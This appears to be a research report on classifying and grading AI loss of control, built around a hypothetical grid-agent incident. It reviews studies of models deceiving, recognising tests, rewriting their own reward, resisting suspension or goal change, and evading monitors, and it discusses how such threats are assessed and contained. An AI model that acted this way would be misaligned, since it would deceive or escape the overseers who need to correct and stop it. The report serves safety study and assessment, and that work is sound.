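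Experiments can give investigators some evidence of an agent's motive. They could run a copy of the agent in a closed test environment, make sure that it receives the instruction to suspend, and vary how much unfinished work it has. If it stops when the schedule is complete but carries on when jobs remain, the unfinished work is probably part of the reason. Leading models can sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence than misbehaviour.

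It is best to classify the behaviour immediately and record the cause separately, allowing "unknown" as an entry. Requiring a motive from the start would leave many cases unclassified or encourage guessing, which is a particular problem for response plans that treat adversarial and accidental cases differently.

### The passive route

Passive loss of control can happen without any system misbehaving or having a hidden motive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen to a whole society. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People influence these institutions *explicitly*, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people *implicitly*, because they need human work and thought to function. In the United States, consumer spending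 is around 70% of economic output, and payments for labour are around 60%. An economy that stopped serving people would therefore lose both its customers and its workers.

If AI replaced most human labour and judgement, both kinds of influence would weaken. Strikes would achieve little if employers no longer needed the strikers. A state that raised most of its money from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Even oppressive governments have needed people to work for them, which limited what they could do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that limit.

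Competition drives the process. A company that insists on strict human oversight may be slower and more expensive than one that lets AI systems decide, and could eventually go out of business.

**Dependence** makes the process hard to reverse. Firms and workers have little reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace, so those skills may start to disappear before AI can fully do the work. Some small-scale evidence suggests that skills fade with disuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began using it. The report calls for more research before firm conclusions are drawn.

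**Opacity** weakens the oversight that remains, because AI systems may do so much work, so quickly, that people cannot follow what they are approving.

These pressures also spread from one institution to another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people may remain prosperous but have less and less say in how the economy works. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get basic necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and materials.

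Critch and Russell tell a fictional story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, then automate the managers. Fully automated firms trade mainly with one another because they are faster, and eventually they can supply all their own needs. By the time people agree that the firms are doing harm, society depends on the firms for food and other essentials and cannot easily shut them down. The story shows why an inspector who tested each system for disobedience might find nothing wrong.

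Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between *decisive* and *accumulative* existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects). A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe results from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

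Accumulative risk differs from passive loss of control because "accumulative" describes how events unfold over time, while "passive" describes how oversight fails. A system that concealed its aims for years would be an active threat that developed slowly. Passive failures can also be fast, as in the flash crash, which took minutes and didn't require any algorithm to oppose anyone. Kasirzadeh's smaller disruptions include cyberattacks and mass surveillance, which people may carry out deliberately. Her account ends in a collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline that could happen while the economy grows.

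### Whether the passive route belongs in the scheme

Stix and colleagues excluded disempowerment as too uncertain to grade, because their method required an estimate of economic damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its section on loss of control to active scenarios and partly discusses similar passive ones under risks to human autonomy. There it describes the possible effects on society as "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack ways to measure them. These are reasons to treat the passive route separately, but they do not show that it isn't a loss of control.

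The case for including disempowerment is that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes this argument and concentrates on what people can no longer do. For example, people who learn about the world from AI-curated feeds may no longer see clearly what they need to correct. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. If they are right, someone using a taxonomy that contains only misaligned and malfunctioning systems could conclude that there was no threat while people were losing their influence.

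Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and neglect feedback that could slow or reverse the process, including political movements and open conflict. He also stresses that people act on their interpretation of events. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

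This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment will proceed smoothly. It is less fair as a criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic, political and cultural pressures could undermine each attempt. There are historical examples on both sides. Critch and Russell point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate, but they also cite the regulation of food and drugs as a success.

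Jedlička's argument mainly concerns how likely the outcome is, and a taxonomy can include unlikely threats. Passive loss of control should therefore have its own category. It also needs its own kind of evidence, such as whether staff can still do a job without AI, because a count of incidents would probably miss it. Officials should count heavy reliance on AI as a loss of control only if people could no longer take the decisions back, since otherwise the category would soon include most offices.

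### The grid case under each rule

At the electricity company, nobody knows at first why the second agent kept issuing orders. Suppose the vendors expected their agents to have a major effect on the grid but, except where noted in the table, not to pose a substantial risk. The classification would then depend on what the investigators find.

| Finding | Yampolskiy | Critch and Russell | Active or passive | Stix and colleagues |
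|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspend command reached only the agent it named | By mistake, before deployment | Worse than expected | Neither | Pure malfunction |
| The same fault, but the vendor knew it posed a substantial risk | By mistake, before deployment | Wilful indifference | Neither | Pure malfunction |
| The agents came from different vendors, and neither vendor had arranged to pass the command on | Unclear | Diffusion of responsibility | Neither | Pure malfunction |
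| The second agent received the command but resisted it to pursue an unintended objective | By mistake, before deployment | Worse than expected | Active | Misalignment |
| The second agent skipped a required approval to finish its assigned job, and would have stopped if told | By mistake, before deployment | Worse than expected | Arguably active | Misalignment, if the goal included the limits |
| Staff found the agent after an hour but left it connected because nobody could run the schedule by hand | No cell for the delay | Worse than expected | Passive | No catalyst for the delay |

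Only Critch and Russell's tree distinguishes a vendor that missed the fault from one that knew the risk and sold the agent anyway. That matters a great deal to a court but not to an engineer who has to repair the command, for whom the distinction between misalignment and pure malfunction is more useful. None of the schemes clearly separates an agent with an unintended objective from one that took a forbidden route to its assigned goal, so the company would need to add that distinction itself.

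The investigators should start with the message log, where they should be able to see whether the second agent received the suspension. If it did not, they have little reason to investigate its objectives. If it did, they need to test a copy of the agent, which will take longer and may not give a clear answer. They can check the vendor's records to find out what the vendor knew about the risk. Evidence of an intruder would move the case to "on purpose, after deployment" in Yampolskiy's grid.

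More than one finding may be true. The suspend command could have failed to reach the second agent, and the staff could also have left it running because they depended on it. In that case, the failed command would explain why the agent kept running for the first hour, and the company's dependence would explain the other eight.

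## Grading threats by severity and persistence

Investigators may need weeks to learn why the second agent at the grid company kept issuing orders. An assessor can grade the event sooner, because Stix and colleagues base their three degrees on severity and persistence rather than cause. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarizes their work, describes severity as how many people are affected and how great the harm is, and persistence as how hard it is to interrupt the "harm trajectory".

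Persistence measures both how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing more damage and how hard it is to halt the harmful process it has already started. The grid company's staff, for example, would have to stop the switching orders and keep the resulting power cuts from spreading. Persistence does not include how hard the damage is to repair. Stix and colleagues compare interruption to stopping a row of dominoes partway, which leaves the fallen ones down.

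### From 130 works to 12 prices

The researchers reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments, most of them chosen for discussing where AI progress could lead. They looked for scenarios, meaning passages that either narrate how an outcome came about or argue in detail how an AI system could cause it. Forty scenarios passed their filter of four definitions, but only 12 of these described the outcome precisely enough to estimate its cost.

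They chose economic impact as their measure because the figures are standardised and easy to find, and because disasters that affect more people or last longer tend to cost more. They found existing estimates for the same or a similar event for half of the scenarios, and made rough calculations for the rest.

One of these calculations concerns a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, in which AI systems running electricity grids impose longer and longer blackouts to keep supply and demand in balance. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15% of demand in the European Union and the United States would go unmet for three months, which is about 82 to 246 million megawatt-hours. They took a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per unmet megawatt-hour from a Texan study of power cuts. This gives a total of $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion, and they used the midpoint, about $2.26 trillion.

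Other cost estimates rest on looser comparisons. In another of Kalra and Boudreaux's scenarios, an AI security system locks administrators out of critical networks until hospitals and ports barely function. Stix and colleagues estimated the damage as if Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria had hit the whole United States. They again took the midpoint of the two results, $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion. For human extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with an older estimate of $600 trillion that values each life at $50,000.

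The researchers sorted the 12 scenarios into seven groups by outcome. Sorting by cause was impractical because most scenarios had several causes that triggered one another, and the researchers could not separate these causes consistently.

| Outcome group | Scenarios | Basis of the price | Estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 | World wealth and the value of lives lost | $543.5 trillion each | 100 |
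| Engineered pandemic | 2 | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity; the cost of COVID-19 | $120 trillion; $14.4 trillion | 96; 89 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | Two hurricanes; unmet electricity demand | $13.3 trillion; $2.26 trillion | 89; 84 |
| Economic disruption | 1 | First three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Large-scale conflict | 1 | Estimates for a US–China conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
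| Human manipulation | 1 | Medical costs of extra anxiety disorders | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 | Sum stolen in the scenario | $3 billion | 64 |

### From dollars to a score

Because the prices differ so much, Stix and colleagues put them on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, roughly their price for extinction, scores 100. The denominator is about 14.74, so each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. A loss of $100 million scores about 54. The grid company's $2 billion has a logarithm of 9.30 and scores about 63.

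These scores are easy to misread because they are not proportional to the dollar amounts. $2 billion is less than four millionths of $550 trillion, yet the grid case scores more than halfway to extinction. The scale's starting point is also arbitrary. If it began at $1 million instead of $1, the grid case would score about 38.

### The three degrees and their boundaries

A *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering and is difficult to contain, though people can eventually do so, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

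The boundary between the first two comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment. The US Department of Homeland Security led this assessment in 2011 to identify the greatest threats to the country, using several thresholds for a "national-level event". Earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure qualified if they caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses. Cyberattacks on data had to cause at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adopted the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which scores 62.

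This choice matters for an electricity grid, which is physical infrastructure. If the nine hours had cost $500 million, the company's incident would be a Deviation, but the American assessment would have counted a cyberattack on the grid that did the same damage as a national-level event. A regulator responsible for power, water or transport would have good reason to use the lower threshold.

The threshold also reflects the size of the United States, where Stix and colleagues assumed a scenario took place if its location was unclear. A loss of $1.4 billion is about 0.005% of annual US output. It would have been more than 1% of 2017 output in Puerto Rico, whose economy they used to estimate the cost of Hurricane Maria.

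The upper boundary is existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues found no accepted dollar figure for this, so they call the line on their graph illustrative. On that graph, bounded loss of control runs from $1.4 billion to about $550 trillion, a range of nearly 400,000 to one. The class includes the grid case and a pandemic that kills a third of humanity. Stix and colleagues expect others to divide it further, which seems necessary before anyone could base a policy on it.

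The exact boundary between degrees matters because Apollo Research recommends different legal obligations, standards and responses for each one. If the nine hours had cost $1 billion instead of $2 billion, the event would have scored 61 and been classed as a Deviation, although staff would have had just as much trouble finding the agent.

### Why no scenario is a Deviation

Eight of the 12 priced scenarios are Bounded, four are Strict, and none is a Deviation. A note on the formula gives the lowest plotted price as $30 billion, which would score 71, but the appendix includes scenarios priced at $3 billion and $6.3 billion. Even $3 billion is more than twice the $1.4 billion threshold, so the Deviation class is empty either way.

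Stix and colleagues infer that researchers reserve "loss of control" for events above the threshold. They therefore think the EU code of practice should not cover a deleted database, though its wording could be read to include one. They treat the lowest of their three degrees as less than a loss of control and leave it out of the rest of their report, including its advice on limiting what AI systems can access.

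The inference is weak because of how Stix and colleagues collected the scenarios. People who write about the implications of future AI have little reason to write a scenario about a lost database. The need to price each scenario may have tilted the sample further. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may help explain why it accounts for a third of the scenarios. The twelve passages show which outcomes worry people who write about future AI, but they are poor evidence of where the term stops applying.

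Their other argument about the EU code is better because it relies on the code itself. Under the code, a *systemic risk* such as loss of control must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, so the deletion of one company's database would be unlikely to qualify.

Deviations still matter even though they don't count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues suggest that some may be early warnings of worse events, and note that people may be unable to tell when they lost control, particularly if the damage has yet to appear. An event that has done little damage so far could therefore be the start of a Bounded or Strict loss of control.

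### One measurement on two axes

The graph behind the taxonomy has severity on one axis and persistence on the other, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both. They had little information on how hard the harm would be to interrupt in the scenarios they had collected, and they considered the two measures nearly equivalent for these 12 cases, though they acknowledge that this would not hold for every event.

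As a result, every scenario has to lie on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show whether severe events are usually persistent. All the scenarios reportedly lie above a certain level of severity and persistence, but this is one finding about cost rather than two.

They defend the shortcut with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more, which is a good reason to expect some correlation between cost and duration. However, an event's total cost is its average cost per hour multiplied by its length, and neither number can be worked out from the total alone. The grid company lost about $222 million an hour for nine hours. An event that cost a tenth as much per hour and lasted 90 hours would have the same total and the same score for persistence.

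The grid case also does not fit neatly into the written definitions of the degrees. It did too much damage to be a Deviation, but if nine hours counts as easy to contain, it does not fit the description of Bounded loss of control either. This mismatch is not visible in the formula's result, which gives the event a persistence score of 63, just past the threshold, entirely because of the damage.

The class would also change during the event. If the losses built up evenly, they would pass $1.4 billion after about six hours and 20 minutes. The incident would then move from Deviation to Bounded loss of control, even if the agent had become no harder to stop.

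The flash crash of 2010 shows the difficulty even more clearly. Its trillion-dollar fall in share values would score 81 for persistence, although it lasted only minutes. An assessor could reasonably object that prices recovered and the lasting cost was much lower, but then the score depends on which losses the assessor counts.

### Measuring severity without dollars

Stix and colleagues accept that economic impact may not be the best proxy. One alternative they mention is to score each affected person from 0 to 1 by how badly the event damaged their health, and another is to measure lost wellbeing. Both would need considerable research before anyone could use them for loss of control.

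Such measures would help because a dollar threshold can understate deaths. For extinction and for the larger pandemic, Stix and colleagues relied on estimates that value a life at $50,000. If an assessor used that value for smaller events, it would take 28,000 deaths to reach $1.4 billion, so an AI failure that killed 20,000 people but did no other damage would be only a Deviation. The researchers do not suggest using the figure in this way, but their scheme has no separate threshold for deaths to prevent it. A scale based only on health would have the opposite problem, because it would give a score of zero to the grid case, which passes the dollar threshold without injuring anyone.

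For the MIT-led survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI over three rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The severity scale had five levels and covered ten kinds of harm. A *catastrophic* outcome meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

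A *substantial* outcome meant 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses. A *severe* one meant up to a million deaths or $100 million to $10 billion in losses. The grid case would therefore be severe by financial losses but below substantial by casualties. Reporting both results would be more informative than averaging them, because a finance ministry and a health ministry need different information. The paper's summary of the scale gives no grade for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

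Including intangible harms lets experts grade outcomes that are hard to price, such as a loss of human influence while the economy grows. But it is difficult to decide which harms are equally bad. Saeri and colleagues warn that their examples for each level may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in harm to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The formula puts these thresholds on a common scale. The scores for deaths in the table below use the value of $50,000 a life.

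| Threshold or event | Equivalent cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| US national-level event, physical infrastructure | $100 million | 54 |
| Lower limit of Bounded loss of control | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| The grid case | $2 billion | 63 |
| Survey's catastrophe, by deaths (1 million) | $50 billion | 73 |
| Survey's catastrophe, by financial loss | $100 billion | 75 |
| Forecasting tournament's catastrophe (800 million deaths) | $40 trillion | 92 |
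| Upper limit of Bounded loss of control | About $550 trillion | 100 |

In the tournament in the table, forecasters estimated the risk of a global disaster. The tournament's definition of catastrophe required 800 times as many deaths as the survey's, but both outcomes would fall in the Bounded class.

The threshold also affects how likely a catastrophe seems. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the survey's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. Estimates from forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the lower figures partly to the tournaments' stricter definition of catastrophe, though the two groups also answered different questions. They add that small changes to their own scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Anyone who quotes the probability of an AI catastrophe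 should therefore state the definition used. Legislators who set damage thresholds also have to choose what to count.

### Timing persistence separately

Some schemes treat containment separately from cost. The Institute for Security and Technology reserves its top warning level for large-scale harm combined with ineffective corrective measures and few ways to contain the problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* first separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, so that responders know whether they have any options left.

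The grid company could use a simpler measure, the number of hours until staff regain control. The table below compares the grid case with three invented variations. It keeps the $1.4 billion threshold for severity and uses one day as the threshold for persistence, for illustration.

| Event | Cost | Time to regain control | Degree by cost alone | With persistence timed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
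| The grid case | $2 billion | 9 hours | Bounded (63) | Severe but brief |
| The same orders on a mild night | $50 million | 9 hours | Deviation (52) | Minor and brief |
| Staff cannot remove an agent that does little damage | $200 million | 6 months | Deviation (56) | Minor but persistent |
| Rolling blackouts | $60 billion | 1 month | Bounded (73) | Severe and persistent |

The grid case is no longer in the same class as the month of blackouts. Its high cost and short duration suggest that the company should find out why the losses mounted so quickly, and perhaps limit how much of the network one agent can switch.

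The agent that staff cannot remove is the most important case to reclassify. By cost alone it is a Deviation, a class meant for events that are easy to contain, yet it has resisted removal for six months. If someone later gave it access to more of the grid, it could do far more damage, and staff still could not remove it.

Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nine hours could mean that the agent was very hard to stop, or that it took eight hours to find the engineer who knew how. The company should record when staff noticed the problem, when they first tried to stop the agent, when they succeeded and, separately, when the harm ended. If staff stopped the agent after nine hours but power cuts kept spreading for another day, the harm would have ended only after 33 hours. A suitable threshold would also depend on the setting, since nine hours is a long time on an electricity grid but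 might be unremarkable for an agent that sorts archive documents.

While an event is ongoing, staff know only its minimum duration, so they can raise its grade as time passes but cannot yet assign a final one. A permanent loss of control would never end, so classifying an event as Strict would always require a forecast.

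## Breaking a threat into the conditions it needs

Assessors need something they can measure before a permanent loss of control happens. A category such as "active loss of control" is too broad to test, but an assessor can list the conditions the threat needs, such as an agent that hides its actions from the people monitoring it, and check whether a particular system meets each one. If a necessary condition is missing, the threat cannot currently occur, even if the system meets all the others.

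This reasoning fails if the condition is not necessary. An agent that cannot hide anything may still do great damage in plain view if nobody can stop it. The choice of conditions therefore matters as much as the tests, and researchers have made that choice in at least four ways.

### Four lists of conditions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the capabilities a system would need for a loss of control from an environment that enables it to use them. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review by the blogger miclchen, the report found that current systems lack these capabilities but are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Different parties are suited to assessing the two conditions, because a developer can measure what a model can do, but often only the operator knows what the model is connected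 to.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Whittlestone and Hobbs, 2026), published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gives another list of conditions, which it summarises as misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. A corrigible system accepts correction, so the condition is presumably a *lack* of corrigibility. Empowerment, in its ordinary sense, would mean that the system has the means to affect the world. This list separates a system's objectives from its response to correction, so a misaligned agent that stops when told would meet the first condition but not the second.

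Uuk and colleagues took eight properties from published threat models of power-seeking AI. *Agency* is a system's ability to plan and act without help, and *autonomous replication* is its ability to make copies of itself and keep them running. *Situational awareness* is a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. *Strategic deception* means creating false beliefs to reach some other outcome. The remaining four are persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation, which the agent showed when it kept going to the coin's old place. They focused on capabilities because they found little research on propensities, though they admit the two are sometimes hard to separate.

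The fourth list borrows from theories of crime, which hold that people do harm when they have a motive, the ability to act and little to restrain them. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts these conditions to AI as misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. It divides the three factors into 13 aspects and measures each one.

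| List | Conditions | Includes the system's surroundings? | Is resistance to correction a separate condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Capabilities; enabling environment | Yes | No |
| Whittlestone and Hobbs | Misalignment; lack of corrigibility; empowerment | Yes, if empowerment includes access | Yes |
| Uuk and colleagues | Eight properties | No | Partly, under self-preservation |
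| Huang and colleagues | Three factors, 13 aspects | Not in the overall score | Partly, under self-preservation and monitoring evasion |

The two most detailed lists cover a system's surroundings the least. Uuk and colleagues deferred to Stix and colleagues on affordances, permissions and deployment context. Stix and colleagues had concentrated on these because capabilities and propensities were so poorly understood. An assessor needs to consider the system's capabilities and propensities as well as its surroundings.

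### Grading the evidence for eight properties

Uuk and colleagues considered three kinds of validity for each of their 19 studies. *Construct validity* is whether an experiment measures the property it claims to measure, *content validity* is whether it covers all the important parts of that property, and *external validity* is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Three of the researchers separately rated each kind as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. Some studies bore on several properties, so there were 25 findings with three scores each, or 75 scores in total.

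Fixed rules turned these scores into labels. Any "insufficient" score made a finding *speculative*. Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" scores made it *highly plausible*, and fewer made it *weakly plausible*. The same rules labelled findings against a property highly or weakly *implausible*. A second set of rules combined the findings on each property. The researchers also estimated how the result would have changed if the raters had been stricter or more lenient.

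| Property | Findings | Grade | With stricter raters | With more lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
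| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |

**Strategic deception** is the only property that is still weakly plausible when the raters are strict. Four of its seven findings were weakly plausible, two were speculative and one was weak evidence against it. But in most of the experiments, researchers told the model to pursue a deceptive goal or steered it strongly towards one. These experiments are better evidence that models can deceive than that they would do so unprompted.

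**Autonomous replication** was classified as speculative because the two studies of it disagree. One reported that AI systems could copy themselves, while the other tested component tasks and found that models fell short of what replication would require. Neither showed a system sustaining itself without help against realistic obstacles.

The rules could have raised the property's rating without any new evidence about replication. The scoring guide gives isolated subtasks with no end-to-end test as an example of insufficient content validity, and one rater failed both studies on that dimension. If a second rater had failed only the negative study, that study would have become speculative, leaving the positive study uncontested. The property would then probably have risen to weakly plausible.

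**Situational awareness** has three positive and three negative findings, but the strongest study is negative and is the only one in the review with a "highly" label. In all the positive studies, the model may have recognised a public test because the test was in its training data, rather than because it understood its own situation. This is the only property for which the direction of the evidence depends on how strict the raters are.

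The other results are weaker evidence. One study of self-preservation put 16 models in crisis scenarios where a harmful act was the only way to preserve the model's goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. In a study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it.

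### How far to trust the grades

All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on another 29. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24, but kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, and 78.7% of the individual ratings were the middle category, "proceed with caution". A measure designed for such cases gave 0.67. The raters rarely contradicted one another sharply, but they chose the middle category so often that the grades barely distinguish good experiments from mediocre ones. They also had access to some of the same AI-generated lists of possible flaws, which may have increased their agreement.

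The labels grade evidence, not probability, so replication could be easy for current models despite its "speculative" grade, and deception could be rare even though its grade is better. Uuk and colleagues did not combine the eight grades into an estimate for loss of control, because there is no validated model of how the properties interact. Their overall verdict of "weakly plausible" means only that no property earned a stronger positive grade.

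The paper selected studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. It argues that this bias works against its main finding, since even a favourable selection produced only weak evidence. That argument supports the word "weakly" but not "plausible", because the evidence for four of the properties comes from one or two studies that all point the same way, and a few unpublished negative results could have changed that direction.

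Uuk and colleagues also warn that high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should release a system to find out whether it can spread. Under their rules, a finding can still be "highly plausible" if its construct and content validity are both reasonable, so a future upgrade to that label would not necessarily mean that anyone had seen the behaviour in the real world.

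The tests cover models only up to mid-2025, so the grades are only a baseline. A regulator who treated them as an upper limit for later models would be misusing them.

### A score for 13 newer models

Huang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are more recent than those in the review but no longer the newest. They used 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

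The five aspects of *misaligned motive* are curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, sycophancy and a bias towards AI. One task tests each tendency openly and another tests it indirectly. For the bias towards AI, for example, models chose between equally competent people and AI systems, and then between unlabelled texts by human and AI authors. *Harm-enabling capability* covers autonomy, cyber capability and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Monitoring evasion* also has five aspects, from recognising that monitoring exists to interfering with it.

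The researchers average the aspects within each factor and multiply the three results:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

Here M is misaligned motive, C is harm-enabling capability and E is monitoring evasion. The tested models scored from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues describe as below a substantial level. These scores look small partly because they come from multiplying three fractions. A model with equal factors would need about 0.39 on each to score 0.06, and about 0.55 on each to score 0.17.

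To test whether the score predicts failures, they built 20 scenarios in closed test environments, with 20 variations of each. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful act *and* a monitoring model missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios, using only the aspects relevant to each. That accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates, so the score ranks models much better than it predicts which situation a model will fail in.

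Even the higher figure is uncertain because it comes from only 13 models. If these were independent, the usual 95% range would run from about 0.54 to 0.95, but they are not fully independent because five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The test and the score also overlap, since successfully evading a monitor raises the score and is part of the definition of failure. In some of the published examples, the instructions also push the agent towards the harmful act, which is the same weakness that Uuk and colleagues found in the deception studies.

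GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although the two had similar capabilities. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in monitoring evasion. Qwen models scored 18% to 33% higher on misaligned motive when they reasoned through a problem before answering than when they answered directly.

### What the newer evidence changes

The largest change is in situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues graded it weakly implausible, but the newer models averaged 0.71 on it. The two results are not directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues measured whether models could identify their stage of development and detect monitoring software in their environment. One of their two tasks also adapts a dataset from the earlier review. Scores on that dataset rose with general knowledge, so it was unclear what the dataset measured.

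That doubt matters less to a developer who relies on safety tests, because a model that recognises a test can undermine it, whether the model remembers the test or infers that it is being tested. An assessor should therefore no longer rule out a threat on the grounds that models lack situational awareness.

Recognising monitoring does not lead directly to acting against it. The newer models averaged only 0.18 for deliberately hiding their abilities and 0.21 for sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising monitoring but showed much less tendency than Gemini 3 Pro to act on it.

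The evidence on replication has changed less. Huang and colleagues again tested it through separate subtasks, so it still has not been demonstrated end to end. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, unlike in experiments, agents acted against a real target outside their test environment. The attack is most directly evidence about agency, and much weaker evidence about self-preservation because there is no evidence of why the agents acted.

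The framework can also help developers choose how to fix a model. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the test cases. Huang and colleagues retrained it on the three motive aspects where it scored above 0.3, and the failure rate fell to 25%. Retraining on all five aspects produced the same reduction but lowered the model's average on five ordinary benchmarks from 86.2 to 83.5, compared with 85.7 after the targeted training. Also telling the monitor about the model's particular weaknesses reduced the failure rate to 22%. These results come from one model and the same 400 test cases, but they are a practical argument for measuring conditions separately.

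### Does the multiplication hold?

If any factor is zero, the formula gives a score of zero. Huang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a threat needs all three conditions at once. They argue that a capable system with bad motives remains controllable if it cannot evade monitoring.

That depends on what the monitors can do. In the grid case, staff watched the switching orders for nine hours, so the second agent was not hiding anything. If it never received the suspend command, it may not have had a misaligned motive either. M and E could then both be zero, making the score zero, even though the company lost $2 billion. Huang and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to measure something beyond ordinary technical failures, but then a low score gives no information about those failures.

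Their experiment does not test the rule at zero either, because every model had a score above zero and so none lacked a factor entirely. Comparing the product with a simple average of the three factors on the same cases would be a useful check. If the average predicted failures just as well, the correlation would be no evidence for multiplying the factors rather than averaging them.

Averaging within each factor causes a different problem. Suppose one model always deceives its monitor but scores zero on the other four aspects of evasion, while another scores 0.2 on all five. Both have an evasion score of 0.2, but if deception alone is enough for a particular threat, the first model is far more dangerous. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in part of their study by using only the aspects relevant to a scenario, but the overall score still has it.

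The factors are not independent. Reasoning increased both misaligned motive and capability in the Qwen models, and Uuk and colleagues note that situational awareness may be a prerequisite for other properties, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. This would matter a lot if anyone read the score as a probability. Suppose each of three conditions is present in 30% of situations. If they are independent, all three coincide in 2.7% of situations, but if they always occur together, they coincide in 30%. Huang and colleagues do not call their score a probability, and they leave the interactions between factors to future work.

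Some of the measurements also need review. One of the two curiosity tasks counts how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and a higher count raises its score for misaligned motive. For a grid operator, asking should lower the score, because an agent that asks what an unclear instruction means before it opens a circuit is easier to control than one that guesses.

The score is best used to decide which models and scenarios deserve closer study. The 13 separate results are more useful than their product for deciding what to do next.

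### Necessary for one threat, irrelevant to another

Apollo Research has mapped how people might lose control through an AI system that does AI research. This could happen if the system is misaligned with its developer's intentions and passes the misalignment on to its successors. This threat requires the ability to influence the next model. That ability is irrelevant for an agent that schedules maintenance and plays no part in training models.

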